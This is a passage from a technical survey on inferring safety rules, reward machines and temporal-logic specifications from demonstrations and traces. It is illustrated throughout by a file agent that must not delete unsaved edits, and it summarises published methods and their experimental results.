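where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′ that C permits. Forbidding an attractive trajectory that no demonstrator took makes the sum smaller, and so makes the observed trajectories more probable. The method adds the constraints that raise this probability most. If each event costs one point and "bed" and "bebd" are the only ways to do the job, the demonstrator would choose "bebd" 27% of the time without a rule and always with one. Ten runs that all take the longer route are then about 500,000 times as probable under the rule.

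*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) applies similar reasoning to automata. It proposes labels for unrecorded traces, choosing labels that make the demonstrations less surprising, and then looks for a DFA that fits them.

Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson developed a version for robots moving through continuous space. A shortest path round an obstacle touches it, like a string pulled tight. At the points of contact, cutting further in would shorten the path, and only the constraint prevents it. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints, express this balance. Given the path, a learner can solve these equations to find where the boundary lies and which way it faces, but only if the path touches the boundary.

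The choice of jobs therefore matters. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, find where their current model of the boundary is least certain, then request demonstrations between start and goal points whose shortest connection should touch the boundary there. On three obstacle shapes with a simulated wheeled vehicle, the models classified 99.6–100% of 2,500 sampled positions correctly, compared with 94.9–99.1% when the start and goal points were random. These accuracies are close to a best case, because the demonstrations came from a program that solved the optimisation problem, which guaranteed that the optimality assumption held. For the file agent, the equivalent would be setting jobs in which breaking the suspected rule would save time.

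### Inventing the unsafe runs

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a learned model to generate the missing bad examples. They first train the model on safe expert runs to predict how the system moves. They then randomly change short stretches of the expert's actions, predict what would have happened, and keep the variants that would have earned more reward than the expert's own actions. They train a neural network to mark the states along those variants as forbidden. A second part of the network's training, based on the KKT conditions, uses the expert runs.

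The justification is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the expert's run earns the most reward the constraint permits, and that a variant, followed by the best permitted continuation, would earn more. If every step of the variant were permitted, the whole run would be permitted and would earn more than the best permitted run, which is impossible. So at least one step of the variant breaks the constraint. The proof assumes a perfectly optimal expert, exact knowledge of how the system moves and the true value of the best continuation. Zhang and colleagues say these conditions are sufficient but don't expect them to hold exactly. Their training also raises the average score over the whole variant, although the proof guarantees only one bad step. An expert also avoids states where failure has become unavoidable, so a learned constraint may cover those states as well as the failure itself.

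On four mazes with hidden obstacles, the overlap between the method's predicted forbidden areas and the true ones, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71. ICSDICE, an earlier method that was also given a set of possibly unsafe runs, reached 0.43. On five simulated walking and running tasks, the new method used 50,000 expert steps, and ICSDICE used the same steps plus 200,000 from worse policies. Robots trained with the new method's constraints violated the true ones 35% to 97% less often, depending on the task. On a four-legged robot called BlockedAnt, the average fell from 82 to 15 violating steps in an episode of 1,000. These are large gains for a method trained without examples of violations, but it must be given the reward function. An engineer can write one down for a robot that should run fast, but it is much harder to say what a language-model agent is optimising when it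 tidies a folder.

The forbidden regions in these experiments are places, so the order of events doesn't matter. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) learn rules about order, written as temporal formulas with numerical thresholds. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning, alternates between two programs. One trains a simulated robot to earn as much reward as possible while obeying the current formula. The other uses a genetic algorithm to look for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the trained robots' runs as possible violate. The algorithm swaps and mutates parts of formulas and favours short ones.

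Suppose the file agent's demonstrations are "ebd" and "bebd". An agent trained without a rule would take the shortcut "ed", and the search might return the rule "no deletion before the first backup". The next agent would obey that rule but do "bed" when the document already has a backup. The search now needs a rule that excludes both shortcuts, and the first-backup rule doesn't exclude "bed". The correct rule excludes both, but so does "delete only directly after a backup". Telling these two rules apart would take a safe run such as "brd".

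Cho, Jang and Park gave their method 20 demonstrations for each of two navigation tasks and 100 for each of two contact tasks, wiping a surface and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. In one navigation task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 units from red regions at all times and more than 0.25 from blue ones until reaching green. The learned formula had almost the same structure, with thresholds of 0.205 and 0.267, and 1.3% of the runs that obeyed it broke the true rule. A rule to visit red, green and blue in that order was harder to learn, and 18.5% of the runs that obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule.

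The average across the four tasks was 7.8%, but this figure leaves out every run that broke the learned formula, so it measures how good the formulas are and is a poor measure of how the robots behave. In new versions of the peg task, robots trained on the learned formulas broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs, though usually by a small margin. The researchers attribute this partly to the training method, which lets a robot give up some obedience for more reward. That seems plausible, because the example formula they give for the same task was wrong on only 11.2% of the runs that obeyed it. Most of the other methods did worse, with violation rates above 85.9% in new settings.

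### Habit and ignorance

The factor of 500,000 for the file agent compares two explanations that both assume the demonstrator dislikes unnecessary steps. If the demonstrator instead backs up before every deletion out of habit, "bebd" is just as certain as it would be under a rule, so no number of runs can favour the rule over the habit.

A learner that assumes near-optimal behaviour can also mistake ignorance for a prohibition. If an agent doesn't know about a quick archiving command, it will never use it, and the learner may conclude that archiving is forbidden. This is a serious objection for agents built on language models, which may well repeat a routine from their training examples even when it achieves nothing.

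Some jobs can expose a habit. With an untouched document, a demonstrator that follows the true rule and dislikes extra steps does "d", while one with the habit does "bd". But someone has to look for this difference, because the inference on its own would count "bd" as further evidence of a constraint and produce the rule "delete only after a backup". The inference could also miss a real rule if breaking it never saved any effort. If no job gives the agent a reason to delete an edited document, the absence of such deletions is expected and therefore uninformative.

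One of Zhang and colleagues' simpler experiments measures the first kind of error. The learning algorithm took as given that a wall limited how far a robot could go in one direction, and estimated the wall's position from a single expert run. For two robots, HalfCheetah and BlockedAnt, the wall was at −3.0. The estimate was −2.98 for HalfCheetah but −2.05 for BlockedAnt, so the constraint learned for BlockedAnt forbade almost a whole unit of permitted ground. BlockedAnt's demonstrations fitted the optimality conditions less well, and the researchers consider the larger error consistent with that.

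An automaton can also encode a demonstrator's habits when the learning method makes no assumption about optimality. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) applied state merging to five demonstrations of nearly the same lava-and-charging task that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave their language model, in which a wet robot could dry off on a carpet. The learned automaton captured the drying rule correctly, but it also required the robot to go from the carpet to a charging station in a single step, as it had in every demonstration that included the carpet. The researchers note that this requirement is correct if the demonstrator intended it, and that more samples would remove it if not.

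They also explain why an earlier method did not learn the same quirk from the same five demonstrations. Its formulas had no operator for "next", so they could not express a one-step requirement. Leaving out an operator prevents a method from learning some habits as rules, but also from learning any genuine rule that needs that operator.

### Supplying some of the rules by hand

In the charging task, the outcome depended on a setting that controls how readily the algorithm merges states. At 0.4 the automaton kept the rule about drying off, but at 4 it became smaller and required only that the robot reach a charging station. Watanabe and colleagues call choosing this setting an open problem.

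Their remedy is to let a person write down the safety rules already known. The algorithm converts them into a DFA, runs each demonstration through it, and tags every node of the prefix tree with the state the DFA reaches there. Two nodes may merge only if their tags match. Under the file agent's true rule, the node "e" is tagged "unsaved" and the start node is tagged "saved", so the algorithm cannot make the merge that produced the first-backup rule from the four labelled traces.

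If no demonstration breaks the written rules, every trace that the automaton accepts obeys them after any number of merges. The original tree then contains only safe paths, and each merge joins only nodes that the safety DFA treats alike, so it cannot create an unsafe path.

For the charging task, the researchers supplied a safety rule: the robot must never enter lava, and after touching water it must not charge until it has visited the carpet or stayed out of the charging station for ten steps. With the merge setting still at 4, the same five demonstrations now produced a small automaton that kept both the safety rule and the goal of charging. Learning first and removing the unsafe traces afterwards is equally safe, but it produced an automaton with 13 states and 36 transitions, and its error in estimating how often the demonstrator preferred each route was about 22 times as large. In a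 further comparison with more demonstrations, restricting the merges was again more accurate and produced smaller automata, but it took longer to run.

In this method, the designer supplies the safety knowledge, and the demonstrations supply the task and the demonstrator's preferences. If the designer can write the file agent's whole rule, nobody needs to learn a harm automaton. The harder case is when the designer knows only part of the rule. Suppose the designer writes that a deletion needs an earlier backup, but omits the requirement that the backup be newer than the last edit. The nodes "b" and "be" then have the same tag and may merge. If they do, and the records also include the safe run "bd", the merged automaton permits "bed". The guarantee still holds because it covers only the written rule.

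## Reward machines and the harms they record

Safe demonstrations contain no harmful runs, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning receives a numerical reward after each step, and a low reward can serve as a label for harm. Several research groups have inferred automata from such rewards. They mostly wanted automata that help agents finish tasks, so using the results to identify harms takes some care.

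### The file agent's reward machine

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define a reward machine by these parts:

- a finite set of states U and a list of events P;
- a transition function δᵤ : U × 2^P → U, which takes the current state and the set of events true at this step, and returns the next state;
- a reward function δᵣ : U × U → ℝ, which assigns a number to each move from one state to another;
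- a start state, an accepting state for a completed task, and a rejecting state for "unrecoverable failure".

The file agent's machine can have an accepting state only if the agent has a task. In this example, the task is to remove the working copy without losing an edit. Each cell in the table below gives the next state and the reward.

| Current state | e (edit) | b (back up) | r (read) | d (delete) |
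|---|---|---|---|---|
| saved (start) | unsaved, 0 | saved, 0 | saved, 0 | done, +1 |
| unsaved | unsaved, 0 | saved, 0 | unsaved, 0 | **harm**, −1 |

The run ends in either the accepting state, "done", or the rejecting state, "harm". The reward is 1 for the trace "ebd" and −1 for "bed".

Since the files on disk are the same after "eb" and after "be", the agent has to track the machine's state u alongside the environment state s. It needs no further history, because the next u and the reward depend only on the current u and the events of the current step. The chance of moving from one pair to another after action a is therefore

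p′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L is the labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy earns the same expected reward in this paired environment as in the original. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, then work without changes. The argument assumes that s itself is enough to predict the next s.

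The pairing also helps with safety. Toro Icarte and colleagues' QRM algorithm (Q-learning for reward machines) uses each real step to update the estimates for every machine state, including those the agent was not in. From one safe deletion, the file agent could learn that the same command would have brought a penalty of 1 in "unsaved". But if its machine encoded the rule "never delete before the first backup", the agent would learn just as quickly that the sequence "bed" earns a reward.

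### Relearning after each surprise

If no reward machine is provided, an agent can start with a guess and correct it as it trains. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), the agent trains with its current machine and compares the rewards it receives with those the machine predicts. If they differ, the algorithm stores the run as a counterexample and infers the smallest machine that fits all the stored runs.

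For the file agent, the learner might first guess a machine with one state and no rewards. This guess fails because deleting an untouched document earns 1. The next guess, a single state in which every deletion earns 1, fails because "ed" (edit, then delete) earns −1, so an edit must lead to a second state. If backups don't change the state in the new machine, it wrongly predicts −1 for "ebd", where the edited document is backed up before it is deleted. The final machine needs only two states, "saved" and "unsaved", because the run stops after a deletion and nothing in the data requires a separate state for harm.

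Xu and colleagues prove that this process almost surely reaches an optimal policy if each episode can last at least 2^(m+1) · (n + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and n the number of machine states. With ten environment states and two machine states, that is 6,143 steps. For the 9 × 12 office grid in their experiments, it is more than 10³² steps, but they used episodes of 1,000 steps. They also replaced the exact search for the smallest machine with a version of RPNI, which removes the guarantee. In a simulated driving task, the method still found optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while two other methods stayed near zero reward for up to two million.

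The proof assumes that the agent eventually tries every possible sequence of events, including harmful ones. This is acceptable in a sandbox with dummy files but not on a colleague's laptop.

ISA, the method in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020), also relearns after a mistake, but it uses the outcome of a run instead of its rewards. It sorts traces into goal traces (which completed the task), dead-end traces (which ended without success) and incomplete traces (which had not ended). An inductive logic programming system, which searches for logical rules that explain examples, then looks for a set of transitions under which goal traces finish in the accepting state, dead-end traces in the rejecting state, and incomplete traces in neither. The method finds an automaton with the fewest possible states. Agents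 that used the learned automata did about as well as agents given handmade ones.

Incomplete traces can supply the label that "er" lacked in state merging. If the environment always stops at the first harm, a run that continued after "er" shows that "er" was harmless. But the main ambiguity remains, because with "ebd" and "brd" as goal traces and "ed" and "erd" as dead ends, the true rule and "never delete before the first backup" both need four states.

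Both methods assume that the labelling function detects events correctly. Parac and colleagues extend the logic-based approach to unreliable detectors.

### Predicting the next observation

The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards can be useless as a memory if the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a simulated world of three rooms and a hallway. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie, but it can see only the room it is in. They draw three machines that give exactly these rewards. The simplest provides no memory of where to look. The second has three states, enough for the agent to try one room and then the other. The third has four states and records whether there is a cookie and, once the agent has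 checked a room, where the cookie must be.

Since rewards cannot decide between these machines, their method, LRM, chooses the one that best predicts what the agent will observe next. Let N(u, σ) be the set of observations that ever followed observation σ in machine state u. The search minimises the sum of

log |N(u, σ)|

over all recorded steps, with a limit on the number of states. If four different observations have followed, a uniform guess is right a quarter of the time, so smaller sets mean better predictions. The rewards play no part in the search. The method fills them in afterwards by averaging the recorded rewards for each state and event.

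This is risky for rare harms. Suppose the file agent never deletes unsaved work. A read can then be followed by any of the four events when there is no unsaved edit, but only by an edit, a backup or another read when there is one. Keeping the two situations apart improves the score. But a single "erd" in the records means that deletion can also follow a read when there is an unsaved edit, so separating the situations no longer helps. If they were merged into one state, and 90 of 100 recorded deletions were safe while ten destroyed an edit, the machine would assign every deletion a reward of 0.8. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the same weakness with a button that switches off a hidden force. The button changes how likely outcomes are but not which ones are possible, so LRM may miss it. For the file agent, one remedy is to record the loss of an edit as a separate event. A merged state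 would then allow five different observations after a read, while two separate states would allow only four each, so separating them would again improve the score.

In tests on 120 problems with a ten-minute limit, a simple search that changed one transition at a time found the best machine, or tied for it, 85 times. The best exact solver did so 60 times. Agents that learned such machines while acting in the cookie world behaved optimally there, while standard methods that used recurrent neural networks as memory made little progress.

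A machine chosen for its predictions also stores facts unrelated to harm. Suppose the file agent's folder can be locked, and a locked folder refuses deletions. Trying to delete unsaved work then brings a penalty only if the folder is unlocked, so a reward machine on its own has to track the lock too. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use two automata, a transition machine that predicts the next observation and a reward machine that predicts the reward. Their algorithm first learns the transition machine by state merging, then adds that machine's current state to each observation and learns the reward machine from these augmented observations. For the file agent, the transition machine would track the lock, and the reward machine could again have only the states "saved" and "unsaved".

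In a 25 × 25 grid with 1,000 recorded traces, the algorithm found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. Without the added information, the reward machine had 218 states, and even with 10,000 traces it had 15. On a 5 × 5 grid, the method took 56 seconds, while two earlier methods ran out of time. A person can check two states in a minute, which makes this separation attractive for safety rules. So far the method works only in environments where the same action in the same state always has the same result, and Wu and colleagues say that it depends on high-quality traces.

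### Learning from an expert's behaviour

Some records contain no rewards. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer the machine from how an expert acts. They assume the learner knows how likely the expert is to take each action in each environment state after each history of events, up to some length. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. For example, the same files exist after "eb" and "be", but if the expert deletes straight away after "eb" and makes another backup after "be", the machine must be in a different state after each. A SAT solver finds the smallest machine that sends every such pair of histories to different states. The method then looks for rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

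Histories of length |S| · k² are always long enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and k is a limit on the number of machine states. If the true machine and a learned one run side by side in the same environment, there are at most |S| · k² combinations of states. Any longer history therefore repeats a combination, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. For a patrol task with 16 cells and four machine states, this gives a length of 256, but in practice a length of six was enough. The solver found six solutions, all of them the true machine with its states renamed.

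In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) also remove the event labels, so the solver must infer which environment states count as the same event as well as how events move the machine between its states. In one test, a robot on a 4 × 4 warehouse grid carries goods from a pickup cell to a drop-off cell and avoids four danger cells. From the expert's behaviour after histories of up to nine states, the method recovered the machine and correctly grouped the cells into pickup, drop-off, danger and everything else. It does not name the groups, so a person would still have to work out why the robot avoids the danger cells.

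The number of pairs to compare grows very quickly with length, reaching 414 million at length nine in a patrol task. Shehab and colleagues therefore let the learner choose its questions. It looks for two histories that about half of the remaining candidate machines send to the same state and the other half to different states, then asks how the expert acts after each. This reduced the patrol task to 292,000 pairs and cut the running time from roughly two hours to one. In the warehouse task, with 100 candidates compared at a time, all 15 trials reached the right answer by length 12, while trials with randomly chosen questions had made no real progress by length 20.

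Both methods are a basis for further work rather than finished tools, since they require a small environment and exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities. Harms are also harder to learn, because the learner needs to know how the expert behaves after entering the danger zone, and a careful human demonstrator never enters it.

### Harm and ordinary failure

All of these machines can contain a state or a reward for things going wrong, which usually means that the task failed. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' rejecting state indicates only that a task has finished without success. In Xu and colleagues' driving task, a car that breaks a traffic rule enters a state with no further reward, and a car that obeys every rule but never arrives also earns nothing. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' office example, an agent that walks into a decoration breaks it, and the episode ends with a reward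 of zero, the same reward an agent gets if it never delivers the coffee.

Giving harm a lower reward than failure hardly matters for a well-informed agent that can always succeed safely, because success earns more than either, but it matters a great deal when the agent is unsure. Suppose the file agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the latest edit has a backup, and it has no way to make one. If harm and failure both earn 0, deleting has an expected reward of 0.1 and leaving the file alone has 0, so the agent deletes. If harm earns −1 instead, the expected reward of deleting is −0.8 and the agent leaves the file alone. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of c for harm, the agent deletes whenever the chance that the edit is safe exceeds c/(1 + c), so a designer who wants the agent to be 99% certain before deleting needs a penalty of 99.

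If the records don't distinguish harm from other failures, the learned machine won't either. If ISA is given one run that destroyed an edit and another in which the agent gave up and closed the job, both are dead-end traces that must finish in the rejecting state. A reader of the automaton could not tell which routes into that state lead to lost work. A reward machine can represent the difference, since Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition allows any number of terminal states. But a learner that looks for the smallest machine will merge two endings with the same rewards, so the records must mark harm with its own event or label.

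### Runs that stop at the first harm

If an episode ends at the first harm, the records contain no events after "ed". A reader cannot tell from them whether the agent could have restored the file from a recycle bin, or whether it would have gone on to delete the backups of other documents. The designer assumes that the failure is "unrecoverable", and no amount of such data can test that assumption. Ending episodes this way is still convenient, and it suits a harm automaton, which never leaves its harm state. A monitor that only has to block the first harmful deletion also loses nothing.

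Ending the run when a harm occurs also makes the effective penalty depend on when the harm happens. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each of ten documents it tidies, and the only penalty for losing an edit is that the run ends. A careless deletion at the first document forfeits up to ten points, while the same deletion at the last forfeits at most one, even though the lost work may be equally valuable. An explicit penalty reduces this distortion, and letting simulated runs continue after a harm would provide the missing records.

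### Different machines for the same behaviour

Xu and colleagues' algorithm learned a machine for the car that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence of events possible on that map. The two machines may give different rewards in another environment. Suppose every run in the file agent's sandbox started with an edit, and the first backup locked the document against further edits. Neither "d" (an immediate delete) nor "bed" (backup, edit, delete) could occur, so a machine for "never delete before the first backup" would predict every reward correctly in the sandbox, but it would wrongly reward "bed" on an ordinary computer.

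Behaviour alone determines even less. Here are two sets of rewards for the file agent, with 0 for every step not listed.

| Step | Original machine | Altered machine |
|---|---|---|
| edit in "saved" | 0 | −1 |
| backup in "unsaved" | 0 | +1 |
| deletion in "saved" | +1 | +1 |
| deletion in "unsaved" | −1 | 0 |

Both machines give "ebd" a total reward of 1 and "ed" a total of −1, and their totals agree for every run that ends in a deletion. If all runs end that way, an agent that maximises its total reward has no reason to behave differently under one machine than under the other. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a family of such changes, known as potential-based shaping, preserves optimal behaviour. But someone who read the altered machine would conclude that editing is harmful and that deleting unsaved work carries no penalty. A learner can distinguish the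 two machines if it observes the reward at each step, but not if it sees only an expert's actions.

Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if both have the same optimal behaviour after every history, and they prove that their method recovers the true machine up to this equivalence. This can leave much about the machine undetermined. In one of their examples, a robot must stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a bad arrangement. It earns 1 at every step after it succeeds, but if it passes through the bad arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random, and its behaviour looks the same after the harm as after success. More than 1,000 machines with four states fitted the data, and so did one with three. In the warehouse task, by contrast, the robot's work never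 ends, which probably explains why the danger cells stood out.

The size of a penalty is also hard to recover. These methods model an expert whose probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's value. If leaving the file alone is worth 0 and a harmful deletion is worth −10, the expert would delete the file about once in 22,000 opportunities. If the deletion is worth −20, the expert would delete it about once in 485 million. The two penalties could be distinguished from exact probabilities, but a log of a thousand runs will most likely contain no harmful deletion in either case.

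The states of a machine learned from behaviour are therefore more trustworthy than its rewards, at least if the expert was close to optimal. An engineer can learn from the states that an edit changes the situation and a backup changes it back. The engineer still needs labels to find out which step does the damage. For the file agent, two labels are enough, one marking "e" as safe and one marking "ed" as harmful.

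## Mining temporal formulas and rules from traces

An engineer with labelled traces can also look for a temporal formula, which states a rule in one line instead of a diagram. Software engineers have searched program logs for such rules for more than twenty years and call this *specification mining*. As with automata, many formulas fit the same few traces, so most methods choose either a formula with a familiar shape or the shortest one that fits.

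### Four operators on a finite trace

LTLf is linear temporal logic for traces that end. A formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first position. For example, the formula b is true wherever the event is a backup.

| Formula | True at a position if | On "ebd" | On "er" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X b ("next") | another event follows, and it is a backup | true | false |
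| F b ("eventually") | this event or a later one is a backup | true | false |
| G ¬d ("always") | no event from here on is a deletion | false | true |
| ¬d U b ("until") | a backup comes, with no deletion before it | true | false |

The last formula is false on "er" because "until" requires the backup to happen. Weak until does not require it, so ¬d W b is true on "er".

A formula's verdict can change as a trace grows. For example, F b is false on "er" but true on "erb". Harm is permanent, so a formula matches a harm automaton only if, once a trace violates the formula, every continuation of that trace does too. Unlike F b, the file agent's rule, G(e → (¬d W b)), meets this condition.

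### From a formula to a DFA

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA. One way to build it is *formula progression*, which computes after each event what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Let φ be the file agent's rule. At the start, the rest of the trace must satisfy φ. After an edit, it must satisfy both φ and ¬d W b. Further edits and reads leave this requirement unchanged, a backup reduces it to φ, and a deletion makes it impossible to satisfy. The three requirements (φ, φ with ¬d W b, and "false") are the states saved, unsaved and harm.

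The DFA can be much larger than the formula. Suppose a rule forbids a deletion exactly ten events after an edit. The formula needs about fifteen symbols. The DFA must record which of the last ten events were edits, so it needs 1,024 states plus the harm state. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

The rule that allows deletion only after an even number of backups has a DFA but no formula, because formulas can express only rules whose DFAs are *counter-free*. Repeating the same sequence of events in a counter-free DFA never makes it cycle through two or more states. Repeated backups move the DFA for the even-number rule back and forth between two states. The file agent's automaton has no such cycle.

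### Filling in a template

Ammons, Bodík and Larus gave the field its name in *Mining Specifications* (2002). They reasoned that working programs mostly use an interface correctly, so common behaviour is probably correct. Their tool recorded a program's calls, used a variant of k-tails to learn an automaton with transition probabilities, and removed the transitions that runs were unlikely to take. They tested it on 17 programs that share a copy-and-paste mechanism. Several of the programs broke the rule they were looking for, and the tool could not find that rule until the researchers removed the faulty traces. An expert still had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces after the first.

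Later tools looked for formulas with a fixed shape. In *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, Lemieux and Beschastnikh describe Texada, a 2015 tool that accepts any LTL formula with blanks and comes with 67 ready-made ones. It fills the blanks with every combination of events from the log, checks each resulting formula against the traces, and by default keeps those that hold on all of them.

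The template "x always precedes y" is the formula ¬y W x. With four events there are 12 ways to fill it, and two of them hold on the safe traces "ebd" and "brd". One is the impostor rule, that a backup precedes every deletion. The other, that a backup precedes every read, is a coincidence in this sample.

The file agent's true rule needs a template with three blanks, "after x, no y until z". Of the 24 ways to fill the blanks, 15 give rules that hold on the same two traces. These include the true rule, but also "after an edit, no read until a backup". Six of the 15 begin "after a deletion" and hold only because both traces end with a deletion. Texada can expose such cases by counting how often a rule could have failed and how often it held. Lemieux and Beschastnikh say that their examples worked because they knew which rules they were looking for, and that it can be hard to tell correct mined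 rules from incorrect ones.

### Searching for the shortest formula

If nobody knows the shape of the rule, a program can search all formulas for the shortest one that is true on every safe trace and false on every harmful one. Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran did this with a SAT solver in 2018. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, explain the method, which tries sizes n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each size it gives the solver three groups of constraints:

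- **Syntax.** The formula has n nodes. Each node holds one event or one operator, and an operator points to the nodes it applies to.
- **Meaning.** For every node, trace and position, a true-or-false variable records whether that part of the formula holds there. If node i means "eventually node j", for example, then i holds at a position exactly when j holds there or i holds at the next position.
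- **Labels.** The top node must hold at the start of every safe trace and fail at the start of every harmful one.

The first size with a solution gives a shortest formula. Neider and Roy explain that without a limit on length, a formula can list the positions at which the safe traces differ from the harmful ones, which gives no information about new traces.

A short formula can also fit by accident. In the four sample traces, "ebd" and "brd" are safe, and "ed" and "erd" are harmful. No one-symbol formula separates them, and the only two-symbol formula that does is F b, because both safe traces contain a backup and neither harmful trace does. But F b is a bad safety rule because it permits "bed", which loses an edit, and even "edb", in which the backup comes after the deletion.

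If the beginnings of safe traces are also labelled safe, as in state merging, F b no longer fits, because it is false on the beginning "e". With all such beginnings added and weak until among the operators, two three-symbol formulas fit, counting a negated event as one symbol. One is the impostor, ¬d W b. The other is e W b, which allows only edits before the first backup.

Suppose the engineer adds the two traces that ruled out the impostor before, "d" as safe and "bed" as harmful. The true rule has six symbols, but a five-symbol formula still fits. It requires every edit, unless it is the last event, to be followed immediately by a backup. This formula fits because the agent happened to back up immediately after every edit in the safe traces. A search for the shortest formula therefore can't return the true rule from these data, although the true rule fits them too. Adding "er" as a safe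 trace would rule out the five-symbol formula. Preferring short formulas helps only when the traces are varied enough to rule out shorter formulas that fit by chance.

### Combining small formulas

Finding a shortest formula is also computationally hard. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) note in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* that the problem is NP-complete even for restricted kinds of formula. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) state in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* that it is NP-hard even if the only operators are "next" and "and".

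Bolt, a tool by Bathie and colleagues, runs faster by not guaranteeing a shortest formula. It first builds all formulas up to size 8, smallest first, and evaluates each at every position of every trace. If two formulas have the same values throughout, it keeps only one, since anything built from the other would behave the same on these traces. If none of these formulas fits, Bolt stops adding temporal operators and combines the formulas it has using "and" and "or".

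This second stage is a problem called *Boolean set cover*. It treats each formula only as the set of traces that satisfy it, and the task is to combine these sets by union and intersection to get exactly the safe traces. A solution exists if and only if, for each pairing of a safe trace with a harmful one, some formula is true on the safe trace and false on the harmful one. Bolt searches for a small solution by keeping the 100 most accurate combinations of each size. If that fails, it splits the traces into smaller groups, solves the problem for each group, and combines the answers.

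A formula can separate the file agent's enlarged sample perfectly and still permit a harmful trace. "There is no edit" is true on "b", "br", "brd" and "d". "The second event, if there is one, is a backup" is true on "e", "eb" and "ebd". Neither is true on any of the three harmful traces, so joining them with "or" separates the sample. But the combined formula permits "ebed", in which the agent deletes an edit made after the backup. The combined formula has no more symbols than the five-symbol formula above, so its length is no reason to reject it.

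On 15,595 benchmark tasks with a limit of 60 seconds each, Bolt found a formula for 14,374 and the earlier tool Scarlet for 11,468. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks. Scarlet did better on one large family, in which the formula lists events that must all occur in any order, solving 1,304 of 1,800 tasks against Bolt's 1,082. On the 11,038 tasks that an earlier program for graphics processors could handle, that program solved 10,948 and Bolt 10,259. A task counts as solved if the formula separates the given traces, so these results do not measure how often the tools recovered the formula that generated the traces, which is what matters for a safety rule.

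### Fixing the shape in advance

Kouteili and colleagues describe the same problem in hardware logs. A developer may hope to learn that every a is eventually followed by b, but instead get "a or not b" because it is shorter. Their tool, GR1Mine, searches only for GR(1) formulas, which state that if the environment meets certain conditions, the system will meet certain others. Each side can include conditions that hold at the start, hold always or recur forever. This form fixes the positions of the temporal operators, so the SAT solver only has to fill in combinations of "and", "or" and "not".

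With three minutes per task, GR1Mine found a formula for all 60 benchmarks whose true specification was of this type, and for 38 of 60 others. An unrestricted miner found formulas for 33 and 18, respectively. A controller can be built to satisfy each of GR1Mine's 98 formulas, but not 12 of the unrestricted miner's 51. One of those 12 was "this request eventually arrives", where the request comes from outside and the controller cannot influence it. The unrestricted miner's other 39 formulas were trivial.

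Separating the two sides would help with a file agent that depends on another program for its backups, because F b would then require something the agent cannot do. But the "always" conditions in GR(1) can compare only one moment with the next, so the file agent's rule would fit only if the records already contained a variable for "unsaved". A controller that satisfies a formula can still destroy work if the formula is wrong.

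### Labels chosen to separate formulas

Additional labels help most on traces where the remaining formulas disagree, so Roy and Huang's learner requests labels for those traces. It finds them by progression, following its current formula and a competing one event by event until one would accept the trace and the other would reject it.

They tested 36 target formulas, 20 over three events with arbitrary traces and 16 in four simulated environments (an office, a taxi task and two grids with locked doors). They ran each target five times, starting from ten random labelled traces. Comparing the guess with every rival succeeded in all 180 runs.

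On arbitrary traces, the average number of labels needed, including the initial ten, rose from 10.6 for target rules of size 2 to 20.9 for size 7. The file agent's rule is within this range if the learner describes harm instead of safety. The formula F(e ∧ (¬b U d)), which is true when some edit is followed by a deletion with no backup in between, has size 6, and targets of that size needed 18.6 labels on average. The safe version of the rule has size 9 because the learner lacks weak until. A single run with a size limit of 9 generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB of memory.

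A learner that stopped earlier was much less reliable. It compared its guess with only three rivals at a time and stopped when none of them led to a question. It succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 trials on arbitrary traces, depending on the order of the rivals, and in 40 to 64 of 80 trials in the environments. There, 60 random tests caught only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests caught 21. The undetected formulas misclassified at most 0.2% of random runs.

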